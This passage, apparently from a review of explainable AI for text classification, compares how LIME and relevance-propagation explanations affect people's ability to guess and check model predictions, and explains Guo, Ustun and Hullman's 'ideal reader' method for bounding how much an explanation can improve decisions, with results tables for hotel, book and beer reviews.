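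In a separate test, participants saw only the fragments that supported a confident prediction and had to guess the predicted class. The table compares LIME's words with phrases chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, which Naveed and colleagues used for product reviews.

| Fragments shown | Guessing confident predictions, reviews | Guessing confident predictions, abstracts | Checking uncertain predictions, reviews | Checking uncertain predictions, abstracts |
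|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, single words | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Random single words | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

LIME was the best of nine methods at conveying a confident prediction, but it was no better than random words for checking an uncertain one. People scored well below zero on average with every method when the uncertain prediction was wrong, which suggests they mostly accepted the predicted class.

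LIME finds words that suit the predicted class even when that class is wrong, which helps people guess the model's prediction but may make its errors harder to spot. For confident but wrong predictions, LIME's average score in the guessing test was 0.64 on both datasets, which means that people usually guessed the same wrong class as the model. Relevance propagation is less selective, and its evidence for wrong predictions often looked unconvincing.

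For one abstract, the model gave physics a probability of 48% and computer science only 7%. The phrases that supposedly supported physics included "derive policy gradients", which a computer scientist would recognise at once. A participant confidently and correctly chose computer science. This reader already knew the subject, which Chen, Feng and colleagues' argument about finding errors requires. Relevance propagation had a significant advantage only on the abstracts, which people with scientific training had judged. It also showed phrases, which are easier to interpret than single words.

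### How much could an ideal reader gain?

If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, they may have used it badly, or it may have contained no useful information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. It imagines an ideal reader who knows exactly how often each kind of text goes with each label and always makes the best possible decision. This reader's accuracy is the highest anyone could achieve with the same information.

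An explanation computed from the text and the prediction can't help a reader who already infers everything possible from them, because it adds no information. The prediction can't help such a reader either if they have the whole text. Human labels on retrieved examples are also useless to a reader who already knows how labels relate to texts. Explanations can help real people only because people don't infer everything they could from the text.

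Write R(…) for the ideal reader's accuracy with the information in the brackets. Guo and colleagues then define:

largest possible gain = R(text) − R(nothing)

gain that people have missed = R(text) − R(people's decisions)

part supplied by the explanation itself = R(people's decisions and the explanation) − R(people's decisions)

actual gain = people's accuracy with the explanation − their accuracy without it

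Suppose half of 100 reviews are fake. An ideal reader would get 50 right with no information and, say, 90 with the full text, so the largest possible gain is 40. If the ideal reader would get 60 right from people's decisions alone, people have missed 30. If adding the highlighted words to those decisions would raise the score to 70, the highlights themselves supply 10 of the missing 30. The other 20 are available only from the full text, so highlights can help with them only if they lead people to read it better.

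Guo and colleagues applied this method to the hotel-review data and to the beer and book reviews. The actual gains, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Task | Explanation | Actual gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | LIME, predicted label | +1 (0 to 2) |
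| Book reviews | LIME, both labels | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Beer reviews | LIME, predicted label | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Beer reviews | LIME, both labels | −2 (−3 to −1) |

For hotel reviews, people without explanations had captured only about a fifth of the largest possible gain. The real heatmap and the similar reviews themselves could supply roughly 26% to 39% of what people had missed. For sentiment, the explanations could add almost nothing to people's own decisions, except for LIME's highlights for the predicted label on book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the failure, though they made this prediction after the results were known. They sensibly recommend testing people without explanations first, to see whether an explanation could add anything useful.

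In the hotel results, a random heatmap produced most of the gain in accuracy that the real heatmap did. That gain could come from people getting better at spotting wrong predictions or from the compliance described earlier, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. With beer and book reviews, the model was no more accurate than its readers, so agreeing with it more often offered no such gain.

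The estimates of the ideal reader's accuracy also need some caution. Almost every review is unique, and a reader who had memorised the data would always be right, so the method groups similar texts and treats each group as one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may no longer hold if people see the original texts, as participants in both older experiments did. They also call the hotel heatmaps LIME explanations in their main text, but in their appendix they describe rebuilding them from the SVM's weights, the type of heatmap Lai and Tan's participants had seen. The large gains in that table are therefore not evidence about LIME.
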